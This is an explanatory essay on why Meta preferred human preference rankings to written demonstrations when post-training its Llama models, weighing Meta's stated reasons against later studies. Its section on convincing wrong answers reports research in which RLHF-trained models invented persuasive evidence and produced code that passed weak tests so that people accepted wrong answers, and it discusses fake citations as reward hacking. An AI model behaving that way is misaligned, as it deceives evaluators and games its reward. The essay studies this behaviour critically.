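Meta also selected prompts for reinforcement learning by difficulty. It alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. It also dropped prompts with "zero advantage", where no attempt scored better than the others, so the model had nothing to learn from comparing them. The final DPO stage dealt with "corner cases related to model response quality".

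In the announcement, Meta doesn't explain what scored the answers during reinforcement learning. It could have been automatic checks for math and code, and a reward model trained on human rankings, as in Llama 2, for conversation. Meta also doesn't say who chose between the answers used for DPO, or how many comparisons or demonstrations it collected.

Scale AI, a company that supplies human annotation, was among the partners Meta thanked for Llama 4. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer, according to FlowVideo AI's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026). Meta spent heavily on a company whose business was human data, but the deal also brought in Wang to lead its AI work, and the price doesn't show how many rankings or written answers Meta now buys. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate Meta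 unit was building what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster".

The first model from Wang's group, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes it as a closed model, a break with Meta's earlier practice. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes its gains to a rebuilt pretraining process and larger-scale reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and penalized long reasoning. The announcement mentions human contributors only in a passage on health, which says Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians "to curate training data". The physicians may have written, ranked or corrected answers, or selected existing material. The announcement doesn't mention preference comparisons or demonstrations, and *Life After Llama* lists the model's training data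 and methods as undisclosed.

In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* introduced a more capable series and again credited pretraining and reinforcement learning, adding that the models had trained on "diverse, long-running tasks". Such a task might be a software project with repeated testing and revision, which is very different from comparing two poems.

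## Why Meta preferred ranking to writing, and whether the reasons hold

Meta gave four reasons for preferring comparisons in a passage of the Llama 2 report headed "Beyond Human Supervision", and added a fifth when it announced the first Llama 3 models in April 2024:

1. Writers vary, and a model that imitates them also learns their worst answers.
2. Imitation can't take a model past the most skilled writer.
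3. People can judge answers they couldn't have written.
4. Ranking takes less money and time than writing.
5. A model sometimes produces the right reasoning but doesn't reliably choose it, and training on rankings corrects this.

Meta published no experiment that isolates any of these. Other researchers have since tested some of them, with mixed results.

### Imitating the writers

Touvron and colleagues write that even proficient annotators differ a lot, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learns this variety, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". Scialom used doctors to illustrate the same point to Latent Space. Most diagnoses collected from a group of doctors will be good, but a few will be wrong, and a model that imitates them all will sometimes give a wrong one. A doctor comparing two diagnoses can usually tell which is better, so training on such choices can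 teach the model to avoid the bad ones.

There is good evidence that models trained to imitate answers copy mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated poor annotators by having a small model write demonstrations to train a larger one. The tasks were math word problems, database queries and following instructions safely. The larger model did clearly worse than when it was trained on correct answers, but better than the small model, so it copied only some of the mistakes.

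Scialom told Latent Space that a model can't surpass the people who wrote its training answers ("you cannot go beyond that if you train on human outputs"). That fits poorly with the check that persuaded Meta to stop buying demonstrations, which found that a model trained on demonstrations was often competitive with the people who wrote them. Touvron and colleagues set the limit higher, at the most skilled annotators, and Meta never compared the model with its best writer. But even the best annotators may excel at different things. If one writes the best poems and another the best explanations of tax law, a model that matched each at their specialty would be better overall than either.

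A company can also get rid of bad answers without ranking, by reviewing demonstrations and rejecting the poor ones, as Meta did. Touvron and colleagues say that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how consistent the writers were.

### Judging a haiku

Scialom's favorite example is a haiku about language models. He says he is terrible at coming up with one in five seconds but can easily say which of two he prefers. "I can actually annotate data beyond my own skills at creating them," he told Latent Space. Touvron and colleagues make the same point about art, which many people can criticize but few can produce.

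A made-up example shows how good the judges have to be. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are bad and training reproduces whatever answers it receives. Training on the model's own answers then leaves 10 percent bad. Now suppose the model writes two independent answers to each prompt and a judge keeps one. Both are good 81 percent of the time and both are bad 1 percent of the time, so the judge's skill matters only for the remaining 18 percent, where one is good and one is bad.

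| How often the judge picks the good answer from a mixed pair | Bad answers that remain |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 4.6% |
| 63% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 11.8% |

If $b$ is the share of bad answers and $a$ is the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs, the new share is

$$b' = b^2 + 2b(1-b)(1-a)$$

This is smaller than $b$ whenever $a$ is above one half, however good or bad the model was at the start. The judges only need to beat chance, not to be able to write a good answer themselves. After a second round, the judge who is right 80 percent of the time has cut the share of bad answers to 2.0 percent, while the one who is right 40 percent of the time has raised it to 13.9 percent.

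The calculation assumes the two answers are independent, which is often untrue. If all the bad answers come from a tenth of the prompts, ones the model always gets wrong, the judge will see two bad answers to each of those prompts, and whichever one it chooses will be bad. This is why Meta had annotators edit code when both programs were broken.

There is also evidence that judging is easier than writing for the models themselves. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model first works better than training the language model directly on people's comparisons, even though the reward model can't contain more information about their preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The researchers tested both approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. In the first, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the second, they trained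 a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the results, and the second approach's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

Their explanation is that a rule for recognizing a good summary is simpler than a rule for writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, it shrank to about one point. It disappeared when they scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with one particular human-written summary. To judge well by that standard, a model would have to know the human summary, and then it could write it out.

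This is good support for Meta's use of a reward model to select among many answers. It is weaker evidence about what data Meta should have bought, because both approaches used the same human comparisons and neither had extra written answers. It also concerns what is easy for neural networks to learn, which may differ from what is easy for people to judge.

### When the more convincing answer is wrong

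The quality of a haiku is mostly a matter of the reader's preference, but an annotator can prefer a factual answer or a program that is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more likely. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on programming problems and on questions about long stories, where the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. People then evaluated answers to 250 questions from each task without knowing whether the answers came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 people judging the story questions had three minutes for each, and the 10 students judging programs had ten minutes for each.

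People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after, people accepted the wrong answer much more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, model trained on ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
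| Stories, model trained on votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In the first of the three settings, people misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. They were judging single answers, but people who were wrong that often when comparing pairs would make the model worse, as in the last row of the made-up example.

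Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the story experiment. Its code cut each story to 482 tokens, when the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

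The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they saw no sign that it was exploiting the reward model. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers said they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long document either. That does describe their own evaluators, who had three minutes for a text that takes about 15 minutes to read. But it doesn't justify training a model to answer questions about stories it has mostly not seen. The researchers defended cutting the stories short by saying that such cuts are common in popular training software.

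The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment came from two simple tests chosen to resemble what evaluators do, not from human rankings. The evidence that rankings teach a model to mislead people is therefore weaker than it first looked, although the critics accept that the incentive exists. It is better supported that rankings are unreliable when the judge cannot check the answers.

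*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar argument about references in model-written answers. Telling whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way requires looking up the sources, which the paper calls "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip".

Developers can also target people's votes in public competitions. On the Chatbot Arena website, now called LMArena, visitors choose between two anonymous answers, and the site ranks models by the votes. Scialom told Latent Space he was proud that an early Llama 3 release had almost matched GPT-4 there. In April 2025, after a Llama 4 model had placed near the top, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. Meta had released a different version to the public. When a model is tuned to win votes, a high rank is poor evidence that it is also more accurate,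 though the tuning isn't necessarily bad for users.

### The price of a ranking

Touvron and colleagues praise the "cost and time effectiveness" of RLHF without giving prices or hours, and Scialom told Latent Space only that "it costs less, it's easier". For a single item, ranking is almost certainly cheaper and easier than writing. Ye and colleagues allowed human annotators in their study one to two minutes to write an answer and half that to compare two. The ratio of writing time to comparison time was probably higher at Meta, because its answers averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words, and writing that much takes much longer than reading it twice.

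Meta collected about 14 comparisons for every one of the 100,000 demonstrations in Scialom's original plan. Unless writing an answer took more than 14 times as long as comparing two, the comparisons took more annotator time in total than that plan would have. Meta hasn't said how much of Scialom's budget it spent on comparisons.

Comparisons, unlike demonstrations, gave Meta a reward model that could score up to 100 answers per prompt without paying anyone to read them. But Meta had to keep buying new comparisons as the model improved, whereas a demonstration remains a usable example. It also had to pay for the curation and quality checks that it credited with some of Llama 3's biggest gains. This suggests that human data still mattered and that cheap, unchecked rankings would have been worth much less.

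### Reasoning the model sometimes gets right

In its April 2024 announcement, Meta said that a model struggling with a reasoning question will sometimes produce the right steps but "does not know how to select" the right answer, and that training on rankings teaches it to. Meta also said that PPO and DPO had "greatly improved" Llama 3's reasoning and coding, but gave no before-and-after scores.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem in three attempts out of ten, nobody has to write a solution for it. If people or a program can identify the three good attempts, training can make similar reasoning more likely, and the model might then succeed in six attempts out of ten. This doesn't work if the model fails every time, because there are no good attempts to select.

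This is probably the most convincing of Meta's reasons, because it doesn't depend on the annotators being bad writers. But the selection may not have to come from human rankings. By July, Meta was also using automatic checks to select math and coding answers. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of human rankings from the effects of the training algorithms or the other data.

### The comparison Meta didn't publish

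To show that ranking was the better purchase, Meta would have had to spend the same amount on each kind of data and compare the resulting models. Neither Llama report contains such a test. Each RLHF version of Llama 2 drew on all the demonstrations plus a growing number of comparisons, so its improvement over the first version shows that the comparisons helped, but not what Meta would have achieved by spending the same money on more, or better, demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues say that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for a high-quality result, but they don't show how quality changed as the number grew.

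The Llama 2 report plots how the answers' scores shifted from the first model to the later ones, and the worst answers gradually disappear. This fits the report's argument about bad writers, but the scores come from Meta's own reward model, which Meta had also used to train the later versions. When Latent Space asked Scialom how much of the improvement in post-training came from RLHF and how much from demonstrations, he answered "100% to RLHF". He can't have meant it literally, because he then said that Llama 2 had needed about 10,000 written examples before RLHF could begin.

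Touvron and colleagues also claim more broadly that the superior writing abilities of language models are "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They cite two 2023 papers, by Gilardi and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that are mainly about labeling. Gilardi's team had ChatGPT sort texts such as tweets by topic and stance, and compared its labels with those of crowd workers. Huang's team had it identify implicit hate speech and write short explanations of its decisions, so the writing covered only a single subject. Neither team compared ChatGPT with the same model before RLHF, so their results show that a model could match or beat paid annotators at certain tasks, but not that RLHF was the reason.

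### Using comparisons to correct demonstrations

Ye and colleagues came closer to testing how best to use human judgments, although they too kept the type of judgment fixed. They used small models to produce unreliable demonstrations and comparisons. Training on the demonstrations still helped, but DPO on the comparisons then added little or nothing. When they replaced the unreliable judge with one that always picked the better answer, DPO worked.

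The trouble seems to come from DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model learned the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented this, but it also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes it had picked up from the demonstrations.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
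2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't just repeat the answers it memorized.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15 percent of the dataset per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the corrected dataset, and repeat.

This beat DPO in all four settings with simulated annotators. The dataset improves as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, the same threshold as in the haiku example. Starting afresh each round also keeps a new model from inheriting the previous one's errors.

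The researchers repeated the experiment with people, who wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions under time pressure and then made 1,000 comparisons per round for each method. One person, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine learning method. After two rounds, the model trained on corrected demonstrations did better than the DPO models. People's comparisons seemed fairly reliable even though each took under a minute, which supports Meta's view that judging is easier than writing, at least for ordinary requests.

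The study by Ye and colleagues didn't include PPO or a separate reward model, so it isn't a direct test of Llama 2's method. Llama 3's method was partly similar to label refinement, since Meta used rankings to select answers and then trained the model to imitate them. The main difference is that Ye and colleagues kept a person's answer unless the judge preferred the model's. Their results suggest that Meta was right to value comparisons, but that good human-written answers are still worth keeping.

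### Models as rankers

If judging is much easier than writing, a model might be able to judge too. Anthropic had already replaced some human rankers with a model in 2022, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but more biased.

The difference matters because noise, unlike bias, averages out over many comparisons. A hundred tired annotators will make different mistakes, but a reward model can still learn the preferences they share. If one model labels all the pairs and tends to prefer longer answers, every batch pushes the chat model towards writing longer ones. People share biases too, including a weakness for confident arguments, so the difference is one of degree.

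In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose between summaries, and training with a reward model still improved the results. But GPT-4o also graded the final summaries, so any bias in its choices would have favored the trained model. In 2023, GPT-4 predicted the choices of Meta's annotators less well than Meta's own reward model did, but today's models are much stronger.

Ye and colleagues also tried replacing a share of the demonstrations with the model's answers in each round without having a human or model judge which was better. The resulting models got worse, even though the same kind of replacement had worked when a small, error-prone model was the judge.
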